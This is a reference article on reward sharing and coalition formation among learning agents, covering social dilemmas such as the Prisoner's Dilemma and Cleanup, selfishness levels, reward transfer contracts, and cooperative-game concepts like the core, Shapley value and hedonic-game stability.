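# Reward sharing and coalition formation among learning agents

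## Social dilemmas, learning agents, teams and coalitions

Reward sharing means basing an agent's reward partly on the rewards other agents receive. Coalition formation means that agents form groups, which they can also leave. Researchers study both as answers to the social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating, though all do better if all cooperate. For example, farmers who depend on the same irrigation channel would each rather leave the yearly digging to someone else, but if nobody digs, the fields dry out. Economists and biologists have studied such problems for decades, and computer scientists have more recently studied them using learning agents, which are programs that change their behaviour in response to the rewards they receive. When each agent learns from its own reward alone, the group usually ends up worse off than it could have been. Researchers want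 to know how far shared rewards, self-formed groups or a free choice of partners can change that.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The smallest social dilemma has two players, who each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, write the payoffs in terms of a cost c and a benefit b, with b larger than c and both above zero. Cooperating amounts to paying c so that the other player receives b. Two cooperators therefore get b − c each. A lone cooperator gets −c while the defector facing it gets b, and two defectors get nothing. With b = 5 and c = 1, one player's payoffs look like this:

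| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | b − c = 4 | −c = −1 |
| Defect | b = 5 | 0 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 4. If the other player defects, defecting earns 0 and cooperating loses 1. Defecting is better by one unit either way, which makes it the dominant choice. If both players reason this way, each gets 0 instead of the 4 they would have earned by both cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone.

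That argument applies to a single meeting. If the same two players meet infinitely many times, mutual cooperation can also be a Nash equilibrium, because each player can answer a defection in one round with a defection in the next. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) builds on this known result. But players can only retaliate this way if they recognise each other or at least remember what happened last time, and in some of the simulations, players lack that information.

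### Agents that learn from reward

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. The rule that turns observations into actions is its policy. The agent starts out acting more or less at random, and the learning algorithm then adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The algorithm is designed to increase the sum of all future rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a number just below one, so that later rewards count for less. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, use γ = 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away keeps a little over a third of its value. They train their agents as independent learners, each with its own neural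 network and its own stream of experience. To each agent, the others are part of the environment, which keeps changing as they learn.

Independent learners drift towards defection in the game above because each agent earns more by defecting, however often its partners cooperate. Suppose they cooperate with probability p, whatever the agent itself does. Cooperating then earns the agent 5p − 1 on average, and defecting earns 5p. This one-unit advantage is the same at every value of p, so all the agents keep learning to defect even as p falls and average rewards drop from 4 towards 0.

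Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, tested almost exactly this case, with 25 agents, random pairing, b = 5 and c = 1. Agents rewarded only for their own results almost immediately learned to defect on everyone. They saw only a number for their partner's group, so they could not repay a particular partner for past behaviour.

Pairs of learners that interact repeatedly are less predictable. *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels* (2011) lists half a dozen studies, the earliest from 1996, in which two learning players often ended in mutual defection. But according to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026), two learners can reach high cooperation, low cooperation or full defection depending on their learning parameters. Where cooperation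 lasts, the players have learned to repeat a successful choice and switch after an unsuccessful one. Players that ignore their experience or consider only the next reward fall back into defection. Self-interested learners therefore have a strong tendency to fail to cooperate, especially when they cannot tell their partners apart, but there are exceptions.

### Cleanup

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent cooperates by choosing a single action defined as cooperation. Few real problems are like that, so much of the research uses small simulated worlds. The most common is Cleanup. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) used it in early experiments at DeepMind.

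Cleanup takes place on a grid with an orchard on one side and a river on the other. An agent earns one point for each apple it picks, and nothing for anything else. Pollution builds up in the river, and the dirtier the river, the more slowly apples grow back. In the settings that Hughes, Zhu and colleagues used for their agents, the chance that an apple regrows at a given step is

0.03 × (0.32 − polluted share of the river) / 0.32,

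which halves when pollution covers 16% of the river and reaches zero at 32%. Agents can remove pollution with a cleaning action. It works only at short range, as the rules in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of multi-agent test worlds, make explicit, so an agent has to leave the orchard to clean. Training episodes last 1,000 steps and start with a saturated river and an empty orchard: nobody eats until somebody cleans. Group sizes vary between studies, usually from five to seven, and in most versions agents can also punish one another, for instance with a fine that costs the punisher a little and the target a lot.

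Free-riding pays because the apples go to whoever picks them. An agent that stays in the orchard loses no picking time and benefits from a clean river as much as the cleaners do, or more, since it is standing next to the apples. Hughes and colleagues put numbers on this in 2025 by having 120 people play Cleanup in groups of five. They counted a player as a cooperator in any episode with at least 76 cleaning steps, and then compared how many apples players took on average:

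| | Apples per player |
|---|---|
| Free-rider, the other four cooperate | 466 |
| Cooperator, everyone cooperates | 372 |
| Cooperator, the other four free-ride | 150 |
| Free-rider, everyone free-rides | 110 |

Cleanup is a social dilemma because a free-rider among cooperators did about a quarter better than it would have done by joining them, while a group of free-riders did far worse than a group of cooperators. Its payoffs are ordered as in Chicken rather than the Prisoner's Dilemma. The lone cooperator got 150, more than the 110 it would have got by free-riding too, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma a lone cooperator always loses by cooperating. In Cleanup, somebody ought to clean even if nobody else will, and the players' conflict is over who does it. The averages come from sorting players after the fact, not from assigning them a strategy, so they may partly reflect who was good at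 the game.

In Cleanup, the standard learning agents that Hughes and colleagues trained in 2018 failed to reach good outcomes for the group. Newer results are broadly similar. In *SocialJax* (2025), a faster suite of such test environments, training on individual reward mostly produced selfish behaviour, and often lower total returns than training on a common reward.

### Teams, sharing weights and coalitions

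A common reward is one end of a scale. The intermediate steps need definitions, and those of Radke, Larson and Brecht serve well. A team is a group of agents that share rewards, with membership fixed from outside. Each member still sees only its own surroundings and chooses only its own actions. What changes is the number it learns from. In place of its own reward R, it receives the team reward, the average over all n members:

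team reward = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n.

If the team is the whole population, every agent receives the population average, and the agents have full common interest.

An agent can also learn from a mixture. In their 2023 work Radke and colleagues give each agent three sharing weights, which they call its "credo" and which add up to one:

objective = ψ × own reward + φ × team reward + ω × population reward.

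Suppose six agents are split into three pairs. Two agents from different pairs only clean, while the other four pick 300 apples each. A cleaner's own reward is 0, its team reward is 150 and the population reward is 200. If the cleaner puts all the weight on its own reward, it learns from a reward of 0, and cleaning looks worthless. With weights of 0.2 on itself and 0.8 on its team, it learns from a reward of 120, and with all the weight on the population, from a reward of 200. Sharing can therefore give an agent an incentive to do work that earns it no reward of its own, but only under conditions that depend on how much the agent gives up to do the work and on whom it meets.

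Averaging of this kind moves reward between agents without creating or destroying any, a property known as budget balance. The mixture also has this property if all agents use the same weights, as they did in these experiments, but it can fail with unequal weights. Suppose one agent picks ten apples and learns only from its own reward, while its partner picks none and learns from the pair's average. They then learn from rewards of 10 and 5, which total five more than the environment supplied. This hardly matters for a training signal, but if the rewards are actual payments, someone has to fund the difference.

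A designer chooses the members of a team in this sense before learning starts, and no agent can refuse to join. A coalition, or alliance, is a group that agents choose to form and can choose to leave. A designer may impose a team that is good for the total reward but bad for one member. In a coalition, that member would leave as soon as it had a better option, so the division of the gains also matters. Designers also do not control every agent. Radke and colleagues point out that full sharing may be impossible among agents from different manufacturers, or in groups that mix machines with people. In such settings, any group that lasts is likely to be closer to a coalition than to a team.

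### Two ways of failing to cooperate

When a group does badly, the cause may lie in the rewards or in the learning. In an incentive failure, agents do what is best for themselves, and this harms the group. Mutual defection in a single Prisoner's Dilemma is purely an incentive failure. Showing the players the full payoff table would not help, because each is already choosing correctly. In a learning failure, the incentives favour better joint behaviour that would benefit every agent, but the agents do not find it.

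In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) draw nearly the same distinction. They call it conflict when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and miscoordination when agents with the same goal fail to. In an experiment on miscoordination, they trained one copy of GPT-3.5, by then an old language model, to follow the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another to pull over to the left. Although both copies had the same goal, together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

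In reinforcement learning, the more common problem is credit assignment, which means working out which action, by which agent, caused a reward. When an agent receives the average of six agents' rewards, its reward changes mostly for reasons unrelated to what it just did. It may learn to do nothing useful, which researchers call the lazy agent problem, or it may settle into the wrong job. In Cleanup, Radke and colleagues found that six agents with full common interest most often ended up with four cleaning and two picking, although two cleaners and four pickers would have earned each of them more. The agents did worse because too many of them were cleaning the river, not because any were free-riding. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023) traces such results to the size of the group that shares rewards.

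The two failures can also occur together. Hughes and colleagues argued in 2018 that dilemmas like Cleanup are hard both because agents must coordinate as a group and because each must connect free-riding now with an empty orchard much later. The human payoffs above also suggest this. If a lone cleaner does better than a free-rider in a group where nobody cleans, then incentives alone do not explain why nobody cleans.

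Confusing the two problems leads to the wrong remedy. Sharing more of the reward is the natural fix for bad incentives, but averaging rewards to give a cleaner its share also makes it harder for every agent to see the effect of its own actions. A low total score after rewards have been pooled could therefore reflect either problem, and one has to check what each agent did to tell which.

No single method settles both questions. Game theory can prove what follows from a set of payoffs and which coalitions would hold together, but it usually assumes players who already know those payoffs and choose well. Learning theory deals with how players learn, and shows when a reward carries too little information to learn from. Simulations with learning agents combine payoffs and learning. The designer attaches rewards to events such as eating an apple, and the agents may find strategies that nobody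 planned, though the results come from one algorithm in one world, often over a handful of runs (eight per setting in the Cleanup work of Radke and colleagues). Models of agents on networks are less detailed but can cover large populations whose links change. Experiments with people test whether any of these results resemble real behaviour. In the first such test of Cleanup, Hughes and colleagues found that anonymity reduced cooperation among both people and agents, but this is only partly reassuring because they had built a concern for reputation into the agents by hand. Language-model agents differ from the other learning agents because they have already been trained on a great deal of human writing, so what they do in a game need not be something they learned there by trial and error.

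## Game theory: when sharing rewards makes cooperation pay

Suppose the two players of the Prisoner's Dilemma agree to share. Each keeps a fraction s of its own reward and passes the rest to the other. Cooperating still costs c and still brings the partner b, but the cooperator now bears only s × c of the cost, and (1 − s) × b of the benefit comes back to it. Cooperation therefore pays when

(1 − s) × b ≥ s × c, or s ≤ b / (b + c).

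With b = 5 and c = 1, the limit is 5/6, so an agent that gives away a sixth of its reward no longer gains by defecting. At exactly 5/6, it is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Below that, cooperating is the dominant choice, because the partner's action adds the same amount to the agent's reward whichever way the agent chooses. Agents need to share more when the benefit is smaller. With b = 2 the limit is 2/3, and as b falls towards c the limit approaches 1/2, which for two agents is full common interest.

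### The selfishness level

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, extend this idea to games of any kind. They add α times the social welfare (the sum of all players' payoffs) to each player's payoff. The selfishness level of a game is the smallest α at which some outcome with the highest possible welfare becomes a Nash equilibrium. At level zero, selfish players can already settle on such an outcome. A higher level means that players need a larger stake in the total welfare before they can do so.

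To compute the selfishness level, one considers each way a single player could gain by deviating from the best outcome, and divides that player's gain by the resulting loss in social welfare. The largest of these ratios is the α needed to keep players from deviating. If several outcomes tie for best, the selfishness level is the smallest α that any of them needs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a player who abandons mutual cooperation gains 1 while its partner loses 5, so welfare falls by 4 and the selfishness level is 1/4. This agrees with the first calculation, because a player with α = 1/4 gives its own payoff a weight of 5/4 and its partner's a weight of 1/4, the same ratio as 5/6 to 1/6.

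Adding a share α of the total payoff to each player's payoff breaks budget balance, because the new payoffs no longer sum to the original total. Apt and Schäfer show that dividing every new payoff by 1 + αn, where n is the number of players, restores the balance without changing anyone's incentives.

The selfishness level needs careful interpretation when the number of players changes. In Apt and Schäfer's n-player Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator pays c and every other player receives b. The selfishness level is c / (b(n − 1) − c). With b = 5c, it drops from 1/4 with two players to 1/144 with thirty, and Apt and Schäfer conclude that the dilemma becomes less acute as the group grows. But α multiplies the players' total reward, which also grows with the group. If each player instead keeps a fraction of its reward and splits the rest equally among the others, the largest fraction it can keep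 while cooperation still pays is 5/6 for any number of players.

In some games no finite α is enough. In one version of the tragedy of the commons, each player claims a fraction of a resource and has a payoff of that fraction times the fraction left unclaimed. Welfare is highest when the players together claim half. If two players each claim 0.25 and one raises its claim to 0.26, that player gains 0.0024 and welfare falls by 0.0001, so the ratio of gain to loss is 24. If it claims 0.251 instead, the ratio is 249. As the extra claim shrinks, the gain shrinks roughly in proportion to it but the loss shrinks with its square, so the ratio grows without limit. Unless the players' interests are fully shared, each gains by claiming slightly more than its part.

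A game can have an infinite selfishness level even when sharing rewards brings the players close to the optimum, because the definition accepts only the exact optimum. With α = 1, which for two players means keeping two thirds of one's own reward, the equilibrium in this game already yields 98% of the highest possible welfare, compared with 89% for selfish players.

### Choosing who shares with whom

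Requiring only that some good outcome be an equilibrium is fairly weak, since the players may still expect the worst of each other and act on it. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) set the stronger requirement that cooperation be dominant, meaning that each player prefers it whatever the others do. Before the game, their players sign a binding contract to give one another part of the rewards they earn in it.

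The simplest contract treats everyone alike. Each player keeps a fraction s and divides the rest equally among the others, and the largest s that makes cooperation dominant is the game's symmetrical self-interest level. In their social dilemmas, where every additional cooperator raises the total, such a level always exists, because s = 1/n amounts to full common interest. If cooperating costs c and produces a benefit b for the others combined, the level is

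b / (b + c(n − 1)).

With b = 5 and c = 1, this is 5/6 for two players, 1/2 for six and about 15% for thirty. It falls because a cooperator in a larger group gets a smaller share of what the other players gain from its help, while it still bears the cost through its much larger share of its own reward.

Players who divide shared rewards equally among the others can give away more than cooperation requires. Willis and colleagues compare two three-player games in which a player who cooperates gives up 1 and produces 3 for others. In the first game, the other two players split the 3. In the second, the players form a ring and the next player receives all of it. With equal division, players can keep 3/5 of their rewards in both games, and no other arrangement improves on this in the first. In the ring, each player depends on only one other, so it can share with that player alone, and everyone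 can keep 3/4 however many players join.

To find the best arrangement in general, they write the contract as a table, the reward transfer matrix, in which each row shows how one player divides its reward. Among the tables that make cooperation dominant, they pick the one that maximizes the smallest fraction any player keeps of its own reward. That fraction is the general self-interest level, and the table is the minimal reward transfer matrix. A linear program, a standard method for finding the best values under linear constraints, computes both. It needs one constraint for each player and each combination of the other players' choices, requiring that defection earn the player no more than cooperation after the transfers. For n players, that makes n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ constraints, or 12 for three players and about 16 billion for thirty, so the method is only practical for small groups or games with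 a lot of symmetry.

The ring is a useful example for anyone designing teams. Agents give up the least reward when sharing is limited to agents that affect one another, and including others weakens the incentive to cooperate.

Two limits of these contracts matter for Cleanup. The first arises when the best outcome requires some players not to cooperate. Willis and colleagues construct a three-player game in which the total reward is 7 if two players cooperate and 6 if all three do. If everyone keeps 3/5 of their own reward, each of the three outcomes with two cooperators becomes an equilibrium, but nothing in an equal contract determines which player defects. An unequal contract can specify the defector in advance, but players can then keep only 3/11. Cleanup has a similar structure because too many cleaners lower the total, so sharing can make cleaning worthwhile without determining who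 should clean.

The second limit is that players may refuse to sign the contract. In Chicken, which has the same ordering of payoffs as Cleanup, a player who expects the other to cooperate can earn 4 by defecting, but would earn only 3 under the contract that resolves the game. Willis and colleagues accept that signing is not rational for such a player.

### Teams and the chance of meeting a teammate

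Inside a team the members already share everything, so the incentive to cooperate depends on whom they meet. Let v be the probability that an agent's partner is a teammate. In their 2022 paper, Radke and colleagues derive a condition on v for an agent that must choose before it knows which team its partner belongs to. If the partner is a teammate, the two split their joint payoff. Cooperating raises that payoff by b − c, so the agent gains (b − c)/2. If the partner is an outsider, the agent loses c. Cooperation then pays when

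v × (b − c)/2 ≥ (1 − v) × c, or v ≥ 2c / (b + c).

The algebra is correct, but the two sides of the condition use different sharing rules. Teammates who meet split their payoffs, while an agent that helps an outsider bears the whole cost. In the experiments, agents learned from the team reward, so the team shared the cost of helping outsiders too.

Applying the average throughout gives a different threshold. This second calculation is this reference's own, not a result from the paper. In a team of n, cooperating with a teammate changes the team reward by (b − c)/n, and cooperating with an outsider changes it by −c/n. Cooperation pays when

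v × (b − c)/n ≥ (1 − v) × c/n, or v ≥ c / b.

The size of the team cancels out, leaving a condition with the same form as Hamilton's rule from evolutionary biology. Under that rule, natural selection favours helping a relative if r × b is greater than c, where r is the relatedness of the two animals. Here the chance of meeting a teammate replaces relatedness.

Because b is larger than c, the second threshold is always lower. Radke and colleagues applied their threshold to 30 agents in 2, 3, 5, 6, 10 or 15 equal teams, with c = 1 and three values of b. An agent's partner was equally likely to come from any team, so v was 1 divided by the number of teams.

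| Benefit b | Published threshold, 2c/(b + c) | Cooperation pays with | Threshold with full averaging, c/b | Cooperation pays with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2/3 | none of the six | 1/2 | 2 teams |
| 5 | 1/3 | 2 or 3 teams | 1/5 | 2, 3 or 5 teams |
| 10 | 2/11 | 2, 3 or 5 teams | 1/10 | 2, 3, 5, 6 or 10 teams |

Defection earns more than cooperation in 13 of the 18 cases under the published rule and in 9 under full averaging. Both counts treat ties as cooperation, with one tie under the published rule and three under full averaging. One of those three is the case of five teams and b = 5. In five average meetings, a cooperating agent meets one teammate, which raises the team's total by 4, and four outsiders, each of which lowers it by 1, so the net change is zero. Under the published rule, defection is clearly better in this case.

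This affects how surprising the experiments are. Radke and colleagues compare their learners' behaviour with the 13 cases, but in four of those, the incentives the learners experienced did not, on average, favour defection.

A larger problem with both thresholds is that the agents in the experiments saw their partner's team number before they acted, so they could treat teammates and outsiders differently. Cooperating with a teammate raises the team's total by b − c, which is always positive, but cooperating with an outsider lowers it by c, whatever the value of b, because the benefit goes to another team. The best policy in all 18 cases is therefore to cooperate with teammates and defect against outsiders. This makes it puzzling that many of the learners came to cooperate with outsiders as well.

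If every team followed that policy, the dilemma would return between the teams. With five teams and b = 5, agents would earn 4 in one meeting out of five and nothing in the rest. They would average 0.8 per meeting, compared with 4 under universal cooperation.

### Mixing own, team and population rewards

For agents with the sharing weights ψ (own reward), φ (team) and ω (population), Radke and colleagues published this condition in 2023:

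φ × (v − 2c/(b + c)) + ω × (b − c)/2 ≥ ψ × c.

The terms have different units, since the first bracket is a pure number and the other two terms are amounts of reward. Multiplying b and c by ten only changes the unit in which reward is counted, so it should not change the result. But with v = 0.5 and no weight on the population, the largest self-weight that still supports cooperation falls from 1/7 when b = 5 and c = 1 to 1/61 when b = 50 and c = 10.

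The slip occurs in the last steps of the derivation, which divide the team term by (b + c)/2 and leave the other terms alone. Restoring the factor gives

φ × (v(b + c)/2 − c) + ω × (b − c)/2 ≥ ψ × c,

and the limit is then 1/3 in either currency. The correction does not always favour cooperation. When v is below 2c/(b + c), the team term is negative, and the published form can make it look too small. With v = 0.2 and weights of 0.9 on the team and 0.1 on the population, cooperation pays under the published condition but not under the corrected one.

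The corrected condition still assumes that only the two agents who meet share their payoffs. The experiments averaged over whole groups. With n agents in a team and N in the population, this reference's own calculation gives

φ × (vb − c)/n + ω × (b − c)/N ≥ ψ × c.

Team size no longer cancels out, because an agent bears its own cost in full but receives the shared benefits only after they are divided. For 25 agents in teams of five, with b = 5, c = 1 and v = 0.5, the largest self-weight is 3/13, or 23%, if the rest goes to the team, and 4/29, or 14%, if the rest goes to the population. Under pairwise splitting it is 2/3. The formula of Willis and colleagues confirms the population result. It allows each of 25 players to keep 5/29 of its reward, which is the self-weight of 4/29 plus the 1/29 returned through the population average.

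A little self-interest therefore harms incentives more in a large sharing group than in a small one. When agents have no self-weight, enlarging the group improves incentives because more of the benefits of cooperation go to its members.

### Public goods

Many dilemmas involve more than two agents. In a public goods game, each of N agents can put one unit into a common pot, and the game multiplies the pot by m and divides it equally among all N. If m is larger than 1 but smaller than N, every contribution raises the group's total payoff, but the contributor gets back only m/N of its unit. With 30 agents and m = 3, it gets back a tenth.

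Apt and Schäfer calculate a selfishness level of (1 − m/N) / (m − 1), which rises with the number of players, N. If each player keeps a fraction of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others, it can keep at most m/N for cooperation to pay. With m = 3, each of 30 agents would have to give away nine tenths of its reward.

Teams need not include everyone, though. A unit from a member of a fully sharing team of k brings that team k × m/N, so contributing pays when

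k ≥ N / m.

In the example, a team of six gets back 0.6 for each unit it contributes, so it should contribute nothing. A team of ten breaks even, and a team of fifteen gets back 1.5. This is the c/b rule again, with a cost of 1, a total benefit of m, and k/N as the share of that benefit that stays in the team. Unlike in the paired game, the rule holds even if agents can recognise outsiders, because everyone shares the pot and an agent cannot help its teammates without also helping the others.

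The gains may be very uneven. Suppose fifteen of the thirty agents form a team and the others act alone. The team contributes 15 units, the pot grows to 45 and each agent receives 1.5. Each member contributed 1 and so gains 0.5, while each outsider gains the full 1.5. If one member left, the remaining fourteen would still find it worthwhile to contribute, and the leaver would gain 1.4 instead of 0.5. If members are free to leave, a team that solves the dilemma for them may therefore also give each of them a reason to do so.

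### When sharing makes equilibria worse

Sharing rewards can make a good outcome stable while leaving bad outcomes stable too. In a small example from Apt and Schäfer, two players receive 1 each if both choose A and nothing otherwise. If both choose B, neither gains by switching alone, however much weight it puts on the other's reward.

In congestion games, players choose among roads or other facilities whose cost rises with the number of users. Sharing in these games can even create a bad equilibrium that selfish players would have escaped. Caragiannis and colleagues studied altruism in such games in 2010, using a model in which each player weights its own cost by 1 − δ and the costs of all the others by δ.

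An example constructed for this reference shows how the harm comes about. Two drivers can each use either of two roads. A road takes 2 minutes if one car is on it and 4 minutes for each car if both are. Each driver lives next to a different road and needs 3 extra minutes to reach the far one. If both use their near roads, they travel for 2 minutes each, or 4 in total. Now suppose both are using their far roads, so they travel for 5 minutes each, or 10 in total.

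A selfish driver switches to its near road, even though the other driver is already there, because this cuts its own time from 5 minutes to 4. The other driver's time rises from 5 minutes to 7, so that driver switches to its own near road, which takes 2 minutes. Each driver is now on its own near road, and this is the only equilibrium for selfish drivers. Drivers who care about the total never make the first switch, because it would save one driver a minute but add two minutes to the other's time, raising the total from 10 minutes to 11. The original arrangement becomes an equilibrium once δ reaches 1/3, and its total time is two and a half times that of the selfish equilibrium.

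Apt and Schäfer also prove that every finite congestion game has a finite selfishness level, so enough sharing always turns some best outcome into an equilibrium. This is consistent with the drivers' example, because the result concerns the best equilibrium and the drivers are stuck in the worst. An equilibrium requires only that no driver would gain by moving while everyone else's choice stays fixed. The altruistic driver therefore counts the delay that its move would cause, but not the benefit of the better route that the other driver would then take.

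## Game theory: which coalitions form and who gains from them

A coalition lasts only if no member or group of members would do better by leaving. Cooperative game theory studies this problem by setting aside the individual moves of a game and starting from what each group could earn. A cooperative game consists of a set N of n agents and a characteristic function v, which gives the total reward v(S) that the members of each coalition S can secure by working together. They may divide this reward however they like. This definition assumes that agents outside S cannot stop S from earning v(S), an assumption that *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) makes explicit.

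In a game with three agents, A, B and C, each agent earns nothing alone, any pair earns 6, and all three together earn 8. A designer who cared only about the total would put all three in one team, but the agents might not stay if they could leave.

### The core

The core is the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on by leaving. If xᵢ is the amount agent i receives, a division is in the core when

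x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ = v(N), and the xᵢ of the members of S add up to at least v(S), for every coalition S.

Edgeworth described the idea in 1881, and Gillies brought it into game theory in 1959.

In the example, A and B must receive at least 6 between them, and so must A and C, and B and C. Adding the three conditions counts every agent twice, so twice the total must be at least 18 and the total at least 9. The trio has only 8, so the core is empty. Whatever the three agree on, some pair can do better. The bidding might go like this:

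| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trio splits evenly | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| A and B leave together | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| C wins B over with a better offer | 0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| A wins C over with a better offer | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The last row is the second row with B and C swapped, so the bidding can start again. Going back to the trio does not end the bidding. From the last row, all three would gain by agreeing on 3.5 for A, 1 for B and 3.5 for C, but A and B would then have 4.5 in total and could earn 6 as a pair.

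The Bondareva–Shapley theorem states that the core is empty exactly when agents could earn more in total by dividing their time among several coalitions than by all working together full time. If A, B and C each spend half their time in each of their two pairs, every pair works half the time and earns 3. The three pairs then earn 9 in all, more than the trio earns working full time.

When the core is empty, some players could always gain by leaving any agreement, but all three may still agree to work together. In *Equitable Distribution in a Three Players Problem* (Szopa, 2014), trainees on negotiation courses played a singer, a pianist and a drummer who could earn 950 francs a night as a trio and 800, 650 or 500 in pairs. The core was empty here too, since satisfying every pair would have taken at least 975 francs. Yet more than 80% of the negotiations ended with an agreement among all three.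 Szopa suggests that players accepted a less favourable deal because they were afraid of being left out. The payoffs in the first example support this. If every pair is equally likely to form and splits evenly, an agent has a two-in-three chance of getting 3, an average of 2, while each gets 2.67 in the trio. But the trainees had to finish negotiating within 40 minutes, and agents that can reopen a deal at any time may behave differently.

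### The Shapley value and the nucleolus

The core may be empty, or it may contain many divisions. The Shapley value always gives exactly one. It pays each agent the average of what it adds when the agents join one at a time, with every order of joining equally likely:

φᵢ = sum, over all coalitions S that contain i, of [(|S| − 1)! × (n − |S|)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)].

Here |S| is the number of members of S, and the factorials count the orders in which i arrives just after the other members. In the example, the first agent to join adds nothing, the second adds 6 and the third adds 2. Each agent is equally likely to come first, second or third, so each receives (0 + 6 + 2)/3 = 2.67. Shapley introduced the value in 1953 as the only rule that satisfies a short list of axioms, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics sets out under *Shapley value*. The axioms require that the agents who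 contribute something share the whole reward, that agents in identical positions receive the same amount, and that an agent's value in two games added together is the sum of its values in each.

The nucleolus, which Schmeidler introduced in 1969, looks at how strongly each coalition is tempted to leave. For a division x, the margin of a coalition is what its members receive minus what they could earn by themselves:

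d(S) = (sum of xᵢ over the members of S) − v(S).

A group with a negative margin could earn more by leaving. The nucleolus is the division that makes the smallest margin as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. If A, B and C split evenly, each pair receives 5.33, which is 2/3 less than the 6 it could earn. Any other split leaves some pair further short, so the even split is also the nucleolus. Under this split, no pair would gain by leaving if breaking away reduced its earnings by at least 2/3, for instance because it had to spend time reorganizing.

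The Shapley value and the core can disagree when the agents are not interchangeable. Suppose A earns 6 with B, C or both, and every other coalition earns nothing. The Shapley value rewards contributions, giving 4 to A and 1 each to B and C. This division is unstable because A and B receive 5 together but could earn 6 as a pair. The only division in the core, which is also the nucleolus, gives all 6 to A, who can replace either partner with the other. B and C get nothing, although A needs one of them. Serrano treats the core as a prediction and the Shapley value as a recommendation about fairness. Both rules are also used to assign credit within a team, where this conflict matters less because nobody can leave.

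### Equal shares

Agents that learn from a team reward do not bargain over their shares, because averaging divides v(S) equally. Suppose A, B and C must use that rule in any coalition they form. Each member gets 3 in a pair but only 2.67 in the trio, so two of them, say A and B, form a pair, and C gets nothing. C can no longer break up the pair by offering B 3.5, because shares must be equal, so the bidding stops with a total reward of 6 instead of the trio's 8.

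When a rule fixes the shares in advance, an agent can rank coalitions solely by who belongs to them. Game theorists call this a hedonic game. Its outcome is a partition, which puts every agent in exactly one coalition (possibly alone). A partition is core stable if no group could form a new coalition that all its members strictly prefer to their present ones.

With equal shares, a core-stable partition always exists and can be found by forming coalitions one at a time. The first is a coalition with the highest reward per member among all possible coalitions. The next is chosen the same way from the remaining agents, and so on until every agent has a place. This partition is stable because any group that might break away includes a member whose coalition formed no later than the others'. The whole group was still available when that coalition was chosen, so that member already receives at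 least as much as it would in the new group and has no reason to leave.

*Partnerships* (Farrell and Scotchmer, 1988) proved that such a partition exists and is unique except in special cases such as the ties among A, B and C. *Core in a simple coalition formation game* (Sönmez, Banerjee and Konishi, 2001) gave more general conditions for a stable partition to exist. One is that every set of agents contains a group whose members all like that group at least as much as any other coalition they could form within the set. Equal sharing satisfies this condition because all members of a coalition receive the same amount and so agree on how good it is. Many hedonic games don't guarantee a stable partition, and the same paper shows that one may fail to exist even if agents care only about the size of their coalition.

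Farrell and Scotchmer found that equal sharing keeps partnerships inefficiently small when abilities differ. Suppose two strong agents earn 10 together and take 5 each. A weaker agent, who would earn 1 alone, could raise their total to 13. With equal shares, the strong agents would drop to 4.33 each, so they turn the weaker agent away, and the three earn 11 in all instead of 13. If the strong agents could give the newcomer 2, they would keep 5.5 each and all three would gain.

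Equal division may still have advantages that these examples leave out. Bartling and von Siemens (2010), in *Equal Sharing Rules in Partnerships*, consider partners who dislike inequality and choose how hard to work. Equal sharing gives these partners stronger incentives to work than any other rule, but their dislike of inequality can also make partnerships too small.

### Who may join, and on what terms

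The pair of A and B lasts only because it can keep C out. *Individual and Group Stability in Neutral Restrictions of Hedonic Games* (2018) defines a second kind of stability, in which agents move one at a time and need nobody's permission. A partition is Nash stable if no agent would rather join another existing coalition or go off alone. Under equal shares, the pair is core stable but not Nash stable, since C would rather join it and receive 2.67. The trio is Nash stable, because an agent that left alone would get nothing, but it is not core stable. If coalitions can refuse newcomers and members can leave together, the coalition that forms is too small. If anyone may join and agents only ever move alone, all three end up together and produce the full 8.

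Under open membership, a Nash-stable partition may not exist. Suppose a strong agent earns 4 alone, a weak one earns 1 alone, and together they earn 5, which they split equally. The weak agent joins the strong one to earn 2.5, the strong one leaves to earn 4, and the weak one follows it again. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) notes the same kind of cycle in a coalition game for language-model agents.

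One remedy is to distribute less reward than the coalition earns. *On the Nash Stability in the Hedonic Coalition Formation Games* (2014) proves that a Nash-stable partition always exists if this is allowed. In the chase above, giving each member of the pair only 1 would remove the weak agent's reason to follow. This rule breaks budget balance, but no reward is wasted here because the pair does not form. The rule works as a threat, so someone must be able to enforce it.

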